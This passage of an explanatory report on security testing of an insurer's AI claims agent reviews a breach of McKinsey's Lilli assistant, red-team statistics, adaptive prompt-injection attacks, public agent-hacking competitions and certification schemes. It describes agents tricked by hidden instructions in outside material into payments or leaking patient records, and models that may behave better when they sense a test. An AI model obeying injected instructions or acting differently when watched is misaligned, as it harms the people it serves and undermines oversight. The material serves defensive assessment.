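On 28 February 2026, CodeWall, a security startup, pointed an AI agent at Lilli, the internal assistant that McKinsey consultants use for research and client work. CodeWall was not working for McKinsey. According to The Stack, it had asked a model to pick out high-profile organisations that published guidelines for reporting flaws. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that within two hours the agent could read and change Lilli's entire live database, which held 46.5 million chat messages. It also reports that the agent found more than 200 documented entry points, 22 of which required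 no login, and that one of those 22 was open to SQL injection.

McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability. Its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) says that the company fixed the problem within hours, and that an investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data. The statement does not address the consultants' messages.

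Outside commentators mostly believe the flaw was real but are less sure how far CodeWall got. Kiledjian (2026) considers the attack technically sound but the claimed impact "not fully evidenced". In *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure Than a Model Jailbreak*, D'Angelo notes that CodeWall never published the exact inputs it used. He concludes that this was an application security failure that happened to reach an AI system. D'Angelo co-founded Promptfoo, which makes AI testing tools, so he had little commercial reason to play down the AI side.

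A good penetration tester might have found the flaw, since SQL injection is one of the oldest problems testers check for, but this was an unusual form of it. CodeWall says that McKinsey's own scanners missed it for more than two years and that a popular free scanner missed it too. CodeWall sells automated testing by AI agents, so it benefits if people believe older tools aren't good enough.

The AI made the flaw more dangerous. Lilli's standing instructions were in the same database, and CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten them with a single command, without changing any of Lilli's code. Lilli could then have given bad advice to tens of thousands of consultants. A tester who rated this as an ordinary database flaw would have underestimated it. The insurer should find out who can edit the claims agent's instructions, because anyone who can edit them can manipulate the agent without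 hiding anything in an invoice.

Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* pairs Lilli with a simpler case, in which a company left databases from an AI product open to anyone who found them. The databases included voice recordings that criminals could use to clone people's voices. A standard penetration test would very likely have found the exposed databases if they were in scope.

### What testers find and what companies fix

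The largest set of figures comes from the Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026*, which analyses more than 16,500 of Cobalt's tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Testers rated 32% of the findings in AI systems as high risk, compared with 12% of findings overall. Companies had fixed only 38% of the high-risk AI findings, up from 21% a year earlier but still the lowest rate for any type of test.

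Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) reports that prompt injection was the most common problem, at 37.6% of AI findings. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more access or power than it should have, accounted for 4%. Cobalt says that two serious AI flaws stay open for every one a company fixes, though its own numbers put the ratio closer to 1.6. Companies did better with APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, where they fixed 77.3% of high-risk findings.

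These figures may be biased. Cobalt sells penetration tests, so it profits when companies worry about AI flaws, and its own testers assign the severity ratings. Its customers may also differ from companies that never pay for a test. The low fix rate is more persuasive than the high risk rate, because Cobalt has little to gain from showing that its customers leave most of their serious AI findings unfixed.

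Cobalt's chief technology officer, in *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, blames the low rate largely on problems inside the models, which customers often can't fix themselves. That agrees with the NCSC's argument, and it also makes it harder to say what counts as fixed. If the insurer can't change the model but caps the agent's payments, one tester might close the finding while another leaves it open.

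The median time to fix a high-risk AI finding rose from 19 days to 36. Cobalt sees this as progress because it thinks companies used to fix only the easy flaws and have now started on the hard ones. That could be right, since the fix rate also rose, but companies may also have become slower.

In Cobalt's survey, 57% of senior executives said their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixing flaws, but only 15% of the people doing the work agreed. The two groups may not have worked at the same companies, which could explain part of the gap. Even so, the insurer's directors should ask for a list of open findings with the date of each, because the chief executive may honestly believe there are hardly any.

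### Why a yearly test goes out of date faster now

NIST's 2008 guide said that a yearly penetration test "may be sufficient". It based this on the expense of testing and the risk of damage to live systems, not on how quickly new flaws appear. It also recommended cheaper scans between tests.

Finding flaws has since become much easier. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) tracks reports of flaws in software for WordPress, a system for building websites. In late November 2025, 16% of the reports came from researchers who said they had used AI. By April 2026, the share was about 66%. These figures are self-reported, but Wordfence pays researchers the same whether or not they use AI, so they had no financial reason to lie.

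HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, reports that the number of valid but unresolved flaws on its platform grew by 131% between 2024 and 2026, even though companies cut the average time to fix a critical flaw by 61%. Valid reports of AI flaws rose by 222% in two years. HackerOne sells help with this backlog, but the counts come from its own records and are probably more reliable than its survey answers.

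Criminals have the same tools as researchers. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a novice who breached 14 companies with AI agents doing most of the work. In September, *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that one person had used AI agents to automate more than 100 attacks and had broken into 27 organisations. When attackers need neither skill nor much time, a medium-sized insurer has much less reason to hope that they will leave it alone.

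If the insurer tests every March, criminals could learn by May of a flaw that nobody knew about during the test, and it could stay open until the following spring. The UK government's guide *Vulnerability and penetration testing* tells public services to test frequently as they build, "not as a one-off check". It would make sense to send the claims agent a standard set of hostile messages after every change to its model, instructions or tools, and to keep the yearly test for attacks that need a skilled person.

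Vendors disagree about how much of this work can be automated. In Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026*, 78% of security teams said that automated tools had missed real flaws. Cobalt supplies human testers, while CodeWall, which supplies automated ones, says its agent found flaws that scanners had missed. Each company recommends what it sells, and the insurer will probably need some human and some automated testing.

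More testing also helps less when engineers can't keep up with the findings. In HackerOne's survey of 111 security leaders, 70% said that confirmed findings were arriving faster than their teams could fix them. If the insurer moved from yearly to monthly tests without hiring more engineers, it would mostly add to its list of unfixed flaws. Money spent on a payment cap or narrower access to records may do more good, since those limits also reduce the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet.

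### What to ask about the scope

A director doesn't need to read the whole test report to find out whether the testers looked at the AI system. The scope and the rules of engagement should answer most of these questions, and the CISO should be able to answer the rest:

- Does the scope name the claims agent, and does the report record which model, instructions and tools it had on the test dates?
- Did the testers send hostile content by every route open to a stranger, including attachments and forwarded documents?
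- Did they test the live agent or a copy, and could the copy open records and make payments?
- Did they try to make the agent misuse permissions that it is supposed to have?
- Did they also attack the payment software directly, as if they already controlled the agent?
- Who can change the agent's instructions, and did the testers try to?
- Which suppliers' components did the scope leave out, and has anyone else tested them?
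- When the engineers fixed a finding, did they limit what the agent can do or only block the testers' wording? Did the testers try new wording at the retest?
- Did the insurer's own staff notice the attack while it was going on?
- What has changed since the test?

If the scope lists only web addresses and server names, the testers probably never sent the agent a message.

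## How much does a clean AI red-team result prove?

Suppose the insurer's testers sent the claims agent 300 doctored invoices, and it paid none of them. The CISO should be pleased, but 300 attempts are too few to rule out a weakness that fraudsters could exploit every month. The testers' invoices may also have been easier to reject than the ones criminals will write.

### What 300 clean trials rule out

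Red teams usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed. If the agent's true rate is *p*, each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that pays one in every hundred doctored invoices therefore has about a 5% chance of passing the insurer's test, in which all 300 attempts must fail.

Statisticians put a ceiling on the attack success rate by finding the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. This value is called the 95% upper bound. When no attacks succeed in *n* trials, the bound is about 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 trials. The true rate may be far lower, and could be zero. The test doesn't distinguish these possibilities very well, since an agent with a rate of 0.5% would also produce a clean result about 22% of the time.

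A fraudster only needs one success. If each attempt has probability *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. An insurer that receives ten hostile messages a day faces 300 attempts in a month, which in effect repeats its whole test. At a success rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of those attempts works is about 95%.

The larger the test, the lower the maximum attack success rate that a clean result leaves open. The table applies the maximum rate for each clean result to an assumed ten hostile messages a day.

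| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on success rate | Chance of at least one success in a month, at that rate | Chance in a year, at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 26% | 97% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3% | 31% |

The claims agent handles 30,000 messages in three days, so running that many trials is feasible. Writing 30,000 attacks that really differ is the hard part. If the testers send each of 30 invoices ten times, they run 300 trials. But if the agent's response depends mostly on the invoice, they learn little more than they would from 30 trials, and the bound is closer to 10%.

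Whether a 1% success rate is tolerable depends on how much harm each successful attack does. The insurer would expect about three successful attacks a month, which would cost at most $1,500 with the $500 payment limit. The head of claims could probably accept that. Three leaked medical files a month would be much harder to accept, and a payment limit would not reduce the harm.

### Attackers who adapt

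The arithmetic is valid only if future fraudsters behave like the testers. But real attackers can see what the agent refused, change their approach and try again.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's own rules). Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team adjusted its attacks to beat each defence, and for some of them used software that proposed attacks, scored the results and improved on the best ones. It also ran an online competition with more than 500 people. Most of the defences failed over 90% of the time.

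Two of the defences make the user's real request more prominent to the model. A standard set of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. For another defence, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters that scan for hostile text failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. One defence depends on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Adaptive attacks beat it 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with it.

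These rates show what a determined attacker with plenty of computing power can eventually achieve, not what share of hostile messages would get through on an ordinary day. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

The experiment casts doubt on clean results from tests that use a fixed list of attacks. If the insurer's 300 invoices came from a public collection that a filter's developer had also used to build the filter, a clean result was likely from the start. The 1% bound would then apply only to attacks like those in the collection.

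On a selected subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human competitors succeeded every time. This suggests that a company shouldn't rely on automated testing alone. It doesn't show that a single hired tester would beat the software, because the human result combines the efforts of many people.

Nasr and colleagues also warn about how attacks are scored. Many red teams use another AI model to judge whether an attack worked, and that model can make mistakes or be fooled by the same attacks. A clean result might then mean only that the judging model missed the attacks that succeeded. The insurer can avoid this problem for payments by counting the payments its software released. Leaks are harder to count because someone has to decide whether a reply revealed something it shouldn't have.

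### What the public competitions found

Gray Swan, a company that sells AI red teaming, runs large public competitions in which people attack AI agents for prize money. The UK government's AI Security Institute and several AI developers have sponsored or helped design them.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated workplaces with simulated tools. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 succeeded. Every model broke its rules repeatedly in every type of task. In one case, a user got a medical assistant to open and disclose another patient's records, which is very close to what the insurer fears.

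The organisers then collected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. A single attack made the models break the rules in 20% to 60% of the tasks. After ten attacks, most models had broken the rules in nearly every task. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so a random hostile email would succeed much less often. The models are now old, and the more lasting finding may be that larger or more capable models were not reliably harder to fool.

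Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks that contestants typed directly to the agent. A tester who only chats with the claims agent is therefore likely to underestimate the danger of attacks hidden in invoices.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second competition, focused on hidden instructions, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and didn't reveal it in its reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

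Despite the 0.5% rate, competitors beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. A company could also truthfully report very different success rates from the same results, depending on the denominator. The competition's 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions, because competitors could look at the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging.

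Dziemian and colleagues say their rates shouldn't be read as rates of real breaches. The competitors could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a fraudster writing to the insurer normally wouldn't have either advantage. But each attack had only one turn, so the competition didn't measure attacks that build up to a request over several messages.

The organisers also reran successful attacks, and many failed the second time against the same model, so a single refusal is weak evidence that the model can resist an attack.

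Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model tested, between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. So a red team that uses attacks collected from weak models could give a strong model a clean result without having tested it seriously.

This could happen by accident. To limit misuse, the organisers published only 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. Anyone who ran this set on one of those closed models should have expected a score close to zero. The organisers offer to run the full set on request and shared it with the UK institute and its US counterpart.

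*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds of the competitions up to August 2026. It also describes a three-week bug bounty for hidden-instruction attacks on production agents, which should be more realistic than tests in simulated workplaces. Reflection calls the bounty the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind, but it is a co-sponsor and so is likely to view the bounty favorably.

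### What developers publish

Some AI developers publish prompt injection results in system cards, which are documents that describe how they tested a model. Anthropic gives unusually detailed figures in its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, including how the attack success rate grows with the number of attempts. Gray Swan ran the benchmark and supplied the automated attacker for the coding tests.

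| Test | Model | Successful attempts | Result after repeated attempts | Successful attempts with an extra injection filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of competition attacks | Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 attempts | Not reported |
| Benchmark of competition attacks | Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% within 15 attempts | Not reported |
| Coding, original attacker | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts | 2.05% |
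| Coding, original attacker | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts | 0.39% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts | 12.80% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts | 18.21% |

The two Opus 5 coding results come from the same 40 scenarios. Gray Swan had trained the stronger attacker for longer and on a wider range of attacks, which raised the success rate from 2.68% to 90.93%. Anthropic considers these conditions far more generous than those a real attacker would get, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the test scenarios themselves. That seems fair, but anyone who had seen only the first figure would have thought Opus 5 was quite hard to fool.

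The original coding test also shows why the formula for repeated attempts can mislead. If every attempt on Opus 5 had the same 2.68% chance of success, 200 attempts would break over 99% of the 40 scenarios, but 13 held. Successes were concentrated in certain scenarios, which failed often, while others never failed.

If the claims agent behaves in the same way, the formula overstates the chance that a fraudster with one fixed plan will eventually succeed. But clustered failures also make a clean test less informative. The agent might refuse nearly every kind of doctored invoice but pay one kind most of the time. If the testers' 300 invoices included none of that kind, doctored invoices could succeed well over 1% of the time once somebody discovered the weakness and told others.

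Results also depend on the agent's work. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attack attempts against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, failed in one coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%. If a supplier quoted only the coding result to the insurer, the figure would be accurate but wouldn't cover the work the claims agent does.

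A red-team result can mostly describe a different model from the one it names. Fable 5.1 has a filter that sends requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, if they look like a cybersecurity risk. In the original coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response, so most of the "Fable 5.1" result is about Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in the 369 cases that Fable 5.1 answered itself, or in the 2,826 it answered when the attacker was stronger. By the 3/*n* rule, the larger sample puts its own attack success rate below about 0.1%, although the filter chose which requests it got, so they may have been the easier ones. A customer would have used the combined system, whose rate was 56.87%.

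Anthropic also admits an error in earlier cards. Gray Swan had labelled some tests of Claude 5 models "without thinking" (without extra reasoning before an answer), but a change in the default settings had switched thinking on. An insurer's testers could make the same kind of mistake, since a developer and a specialist testing company did.

Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. But in tests without the usual extra safeguards, it refused openly malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. The prompt injection results matter more to the insurer, which worries mainly about invoices from strangers, while the refusal rate would matter more to a company worried about its own staff misusing an agent.

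OpenAI publishes similar figures. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August 2026 the company's automated red team succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attacks on its GPT-5.6 Sol model. Attacks that hid instructions in outside material succeeded 3.77% of the time on average, about 75 times as often. TechRepublic points out that neither number is the probability of a breach in real use.

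Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures are useful for choosing a model and for seeing how quickly a low rate can rise when the attacker gets better or has more tries. It would be wrong to rank the two companies by these percentages, because the attacks, scenarios and safeguards all differed. The insurer also can't work out its monthly risk by putting 3.77% into the formula, because OpenAI didn't test the claims agent.

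### A model that recognises the test

A model may behave differently if something suggests it is being tested, much as people drive more carefully when they see a police car. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The claims agent might detect a test from customer names like "Test User 7", or from 300 suspicious invoices arriving in an hour. If it then became more careful, a clean result would be weak evidence of how it behaves in normal use.

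Developers take this possibility seriously, at least in their tests of whether a model pursues unintended goals. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures in those tests "does not establish reliability across settings" and told readers to take its findings on evaluation awareness into account. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

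Nobody knows how much an agent's suspicion that it is being tested affects the results of tests with doctored invoices. The insurer can cheaply reduce the problem by making the test data look like real claims and mixing hostile invoices with ordinary ones over several weeks. Fixed limits in the payment software don't have this problem, because they work the same way whether or not the agent suspects a test.

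### Is red teaming just theatre?

Some researchers think much of what companies call red teaming is for show. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), compared published exercises and found that they differed in purpose, what the testers attacked, who took part and what happened to the results. They argued that treating red teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater".

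This could happen at the insurer. The company chooses the testers and decides how long they get, so if it wanted a clean result, it could hire cheap testers for two days. If nobody agrees in advance what counts as a failure, somebody can explain away a bad result afterwards by arguing that the agent did pay the invoice, but a clerk would probably have noticed. The marketing department could then announce that the agent "passed red teaming". No outsider could check this, because it doesn't refer to any particular test.

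Red teaming does find real faults, including ones nobody was looking for. In its coding tests, Anthropic found that a filter meant to prevent cyber misuse was passing requests to an older model that attackers could fool, and the company says it is working on how its filters interact. Reading the design documents probably wouldn't have shown how often this happened. The competition organisers also gave each participating developer the attacks that had worked on its own models, so it could use them to improve the next ones.

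Red teaming can also measure change. In the earlier example, the claims agent paid six of 200 doctored invoices, a rate of 3%. Suppose the engineers move the payment checks into separate software, the testers send another 200 invoices of the same kind, and the agent pays none of them. If the rate were still 3%, the chance of that result would be only about 0.2%. The insurer can be confident that the agent has improved against that kind of invoice, even though the new upper bound on the rate is as high as 1.5%.

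This comparison works only if the attacks stay equally strong. Stronger attacks raised the success rate against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93%, though the model itself had not become worse. The insurer's attack success rate might also rise because it hired better testers, and a board that punished the CISO for this would soon get worse testers. The insurer can track changes with the standard set of messages it sends after every update, as long as it reports those results separately from the results of new attacks and keeps the set away from the engineers.

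The critics are right about the announcements but less right about the testing. A failure is good evidence on its own, because one payment to a fraudster proves that the agent can make one. How much a clean result proves depends much more on how hard the testers tried. Nasr and colleagues similarly argue that a test can never prove a defence robust, and that the most testers can do is try as hard as possible to break it and fail.

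### What a red-team report has to state

Without some basic facts about the test, nobody can use the 3/*n* rule or compare this year's result with last year's. A report that the insurer wants to use as evidence should answer the same questions about scope as a penetration test report, including what the testers left out. It should also state:

- the model's settings, which safeguards were on, and whether another model answered any of the requests;
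- what counted as a success, who decided this before the test began, and whether a person, a model or the payment software did the scoring;
- how many different attacks the testers used, how often they repeated each one, and what they used as the denominator;
- the results for each route and each kind of harm, since an average can hide one invoice that nearly always works;
- where the attacks came from, how much the testers knew about the defences, and how long they had to adapt;
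- every success, including those the engineers have since fixed;
- the upper bound for each clean result, and the reasons why the real rate might be higher.

The number of attacks is probably the easiest detail to get, but how long the testers had to adapt may be the most revealing. A tester can send three hundred messages from a list in an afternoon. Two skilled people who spend two weeks studying the agent's refusals might send fewer messages and learn much more.

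For the claims agent, a usable finding could be as short as this: "Between 2 and 13 March, two testers who knew how the payment checks worked sent the live agent 60 doctored invoices, five times each. The payment software released no money. Such attacks could still succeed up to 1% of the time if the repeats count as separate trials, or up to 5% if they do not. The testers did not try scanned attachments."

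## Can certificates, audits and supplier reports replace a company's own tests?

The model supplier's certificates can't replace the insurer's own test of its claims agent, because the supplier's auditors never saw the insurer's data, tools or permissions. But the certificates are free, while two weeks of skilled testing is expensive. They can save the insurer a lot of work, mostly by covering things it couldn't check itself, such as who can get into the supplier's data centres.

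### What auditors check in an ordinary audit

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages AI. An accredited certification body checks that the company has policies, assigned roles, risk assessments and a process for improving them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year, and the company can show it to anyone. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management system, not an agent's behaviour. So a certified supplier could document its prompt injection risks thoroughly and still sell a model that follows hidden instructions.

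In a SOC 2 Type II report, an independent accountant signs an opinion, called an attestation, that the supplier's controls operated over a period, often six to twelve months. If the supplier says it closes the accounts of departing staff within a day, the accountant checks a sample of those accounts. The supplier usually shares the report only with customers who agree to keep it confidential. The report has no formal expiry date, but most buyers want one less than a year old.

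The supplier decides much of what a SOC 2 report covers, and the accountant who prepares it does not have to test the model with hostile messages. In its *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers*, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, tells auditors to check whether earlier SOC 2 and ISO reports covered AI-specific risks, which suggests that some do not.

The insurer's CISO should look for the report's list of "complementary user entity controls", the safeguards the accountant assumed customers would provide themselves. For a rented model, these might include protecting the access keys and limiting the data that customers send. If the insurer lacks these safeguards, it can't rely on the accountant's favorable opinion of the supplier. The report may also leave out subcontractors, such as the company that hosts the model.

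### Certificates written for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance runs STAR for AI, a scheme based on its AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security controls. Linford & Co's *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001* dates the current version, 1.1, to July 2026. At Level 1, a supplier fills in a questionnaire about its own controls, and nobody else audits the answers. The Alliance offers an extra badge if software validates them, according to its *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*.

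The requirements for STAR for AI Level 2 have changed since its launch in November 2025, when Cloud Security Alliance (2025) named Microsoft and Zendesk as the first holders. At first, a company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and an automated score, according to the Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. The Alliance's *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026) then set rules for certification bodies to assess the matrix as part of an ISO audit. An early Level 2 listing may therefore be based on a supplier's own answers, scored by software, while later listings are based on controls that an auditor has checked. The matrix's requirements on attacks are still not very strict, and the Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers* recommends yearly independent assessments, with adversarial testing "where applicable".

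HITRUST, a US certification body, adds up to 44 AI requirements to one of its ordinary security assessments. One requires a security assessment of the AI system, such as red teaming or a penetration test, before deploying a new model, before major changes to the supporting infrastructure, and at least once a year. HITRUST suggests that its outside assessors check a sample of test reports to confirm that the tests took place and that the company acted on the results. The assessors don't have to attack the system themselves.

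A company can earn HITRUST's AI certificate without a perfect score. *HAA 2024-008* (2024) sets a minimum average score of 83 for one version of the certificate and 62 for the other. A company that scores 90 on 40 requirements and zero on a 41st, security testing, would still average almost 88, which is above both minimums.

HITRUST won't certify a company that only uses someone else's AI product. But the insurer would probably qualify because it has connected a rented model to its own software. HITRUST's examples of eligible companies include a lender whose own system recommends whether to approve a loan.

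AIUC-1 comes closest to testing what the insurer cares about. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025 for vendors of AI agents. AIUC tests the agent by attacking it, and an accredited auditor assesses the rest of the evidence. Schellman, the first such auditor, lists prompt injection, data leakage and unsafe tool calls among the risks that AIUC tests for in production systems. Sensiba, another auditor, says that an agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts and that the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, the certificate lasts 12 months and requires technical tests at least every three months.

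If the insurer had bought a complete claims agent from a vendor, an AIUC-1 report on that agent could be quite good evidence. But the vendor chooses the auditor and which agent, tools and data flows the certificate covers. Zeltser is more worried that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that goes with them. According to Schellman, AIUC also helps the vendor fix gaps before the tests begin.

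Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which charged the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that a bad certificate would cost them money in insurance losses. That is a reasonable answer if AIUC keeps much of the risk. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1* describes the insurance as going through Lloyd's of London, so other insurers may bear some of the losses and would then have their own reason to check the tests.

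Since July 2026, AIUC-1 holders have been able to display its trustmark in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*). A supplier whose listing shows both this trustmark and the alliance's own badge may not have had its agent tested twice.

### Standards and guides

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a European standard that covers AI systems from design to retirement. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. The AI Standards Hub suggests that companies refer to it in their requirements for suppliers. In January 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported that ETSI was still developing the document for assessing whether systems meet the standard. If a supplier claims to meet it, the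 insurer should ask who verified that claim.

The US equivalents are less complete. NIST is writing "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS)* lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026, but no full public draft. The overlays for AI agents, which the insurer would need, are still only proposed. The project was called COSAiS until October 2026, when NIST renamed it to comply with an executive order on terminology.

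NIST also planned a fuller draft of its Cyber AI Profile for 2026, but the profile offers guidelines, not a certificate. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, released the first version of its AI Testing Guide in November 2025. The guide describes tests of an AI system's application, model, infrastructure and data. It could help the insurer's testers plan their work, but a supplier's claim that it "follows OWASP" does not mean it has passed any assessment.

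| Document | Does it require attacks on the live system? | Who tests or checks | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | Certification body audits the management system | Three years, with yearly audits |
| SOC 2 Type II | No | Accountant tests samples of controls | No expiry date, but covers a past period |
| STAR for AI Level 1 | No | Supplier assesses itself; software may score the answers | Supplier should update it yearly |
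| STAR for AI Level 2 | Adversarial testing only "where applicable" | Certification body, or automated scoring in the first version | Follows the ISO certificate |
| HITRUST AI certificate | Security tests before new models and yearly, not necessarily on the live system | Company arranges tests; assessor samples the reports | One or two years |
| AIUC-1 | Yes | AIUC attacks the agent; auditor reviews evidence | 12 months, with tests at least quarterly |
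| ETSI EN 304 223 | Tests before deployment, with no set method | Supplier and deployer, preferably using independent testers | No certificate to lapse |
| NIST overlays and Cyber AI Profile | No | Nobody; these are unfinished guidelines | No certificate to lapse |
| OWASP AI Testing Guide | Describes such tests but can't require them | Whoever uses the guide | No certificate to lapse |

### Which tests belong to the supplier

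The ETSI standard divides the work between "Developers", who create or adapt an AI model or system, and "System Operators", who deploy it. The insurer is an operator and probably also a developer, since its own staff turned a rented model into a claims agent.

ETSI's standards require ("shall") the supplier to test a model before releasing it, and the insurer to test its system before deployment, with the supplier's support. Both must also rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use. The standards only recommend ("should") that the supplier share its findings, give customers a preview of changes and offer versioned interfaces, so the supplier could meet every requirement without showing the insurer any test results.

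One useful exception is that the standard requires developers to tell operators about security threats they cannot resolve. A supplier that follows it should therefore at least admit in writing that prompt injection is one of them.

HITRUST also requires a company and its supplier to each do their own security testing independently. It lets a company reuse, or "inherit", results from a supplier's HITRUST assessment for 25 of the 44 AI requirements, at least in part, but security testing is not one of them. HITRUST promotes inheritance as a way to save customers money, so its refusal to allow it here is fairly strong evidence that a supplier's tests can't replace the company's own.

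Under EU rules that supplement DORA, a financial company may use certificates and outside audit reports to check a technology supplier. For services that support critical or important functions, it must not rely solely on them over time. It must also check that the reports are current and cover the right systems, and keep the right to carry out its own audits. These rules concern audits of the supplier, so they don't specify how often an insurer should test its own agent by attacking it.

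### Testing a model that belongs to somebody else

If the agent pays a doctored invoice, the testers can't look inside the model to learn whether the cause was its training, the supplier's filters or the insurer's own instructions. They can still confirm that the payment went out, and the insurer can change the agent's instructions and permissions whatever the cause.

Red teams try to get round a model's safeguards, which suppliers' terms of use often forbid without permission. If a red team starts without telling the supplier, an automated system could suspend the insurer's account and stop the claims agent working for real customers. The insurer should get written permission that names its testers and covers the methods they will use. A separate account for testing is safer, provided it has the same settings and filters as the live one.

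Suppliers can also change a model after it has been tested. Some let a customer "pin" a dated version, which would keep the insurer's agent on the model its testers attacked. Pinning is worth having, but suppliers eventually retire old versions, and pinning may not freeze the filters around the model or the rules for sending some requests to another model. That other model can end up answering most of the requests, as the coding tests of Fable 5.1 showed.

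### What to ask the supplier for

To avoid the gaps that APRA found in supplier contracts, the insurer could start by asking for:

- the system card and any unpublished test summary for the version it will use, including the safeguards that were on;
- full audit reports instead of logos, with the scope, the exceptions and the list of controls left to customers;
- permission to attack its own agent, and a contact who can deal with serious findings;
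- a pinned version, and notice of changes to the model, filters or routing that is long enough to rerun the tests;
- notice of security incidents, early enough for the insurer to meet its own reporting deadlines;
- a right to audit the supplier, alone or together with other customers;
- an explanation of where the insurer's data goes, how long the supplier keeps it and whether it trains models on it;
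- enough time and help to move to another supplier.

Outside reports on the supplier's model need careful reading, because an assessor could confirm that the supplier ran its tests correctly without trying any new attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes "confirmatory" assessments, which examine how well a developer did its own tests, from "robustness" assessments, which apply independent methods.

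A medium-sized insurer won't get everything on this list from a large AI developer. If it can't get notice of changes, it can run its standard set of hostile messages every night and look for sudden differences. This won't catch every change, but it is better than waiting for customers to notice. It is a more serious problem if the supplier refuses permission to test. The insurer could still test the payment software and access limits separately from the model. It would then have to assume that fraudsters can manipulate the model, and limit the agent to permissions it could tolerate a fraudster having.

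### Will insurance cover the gap?

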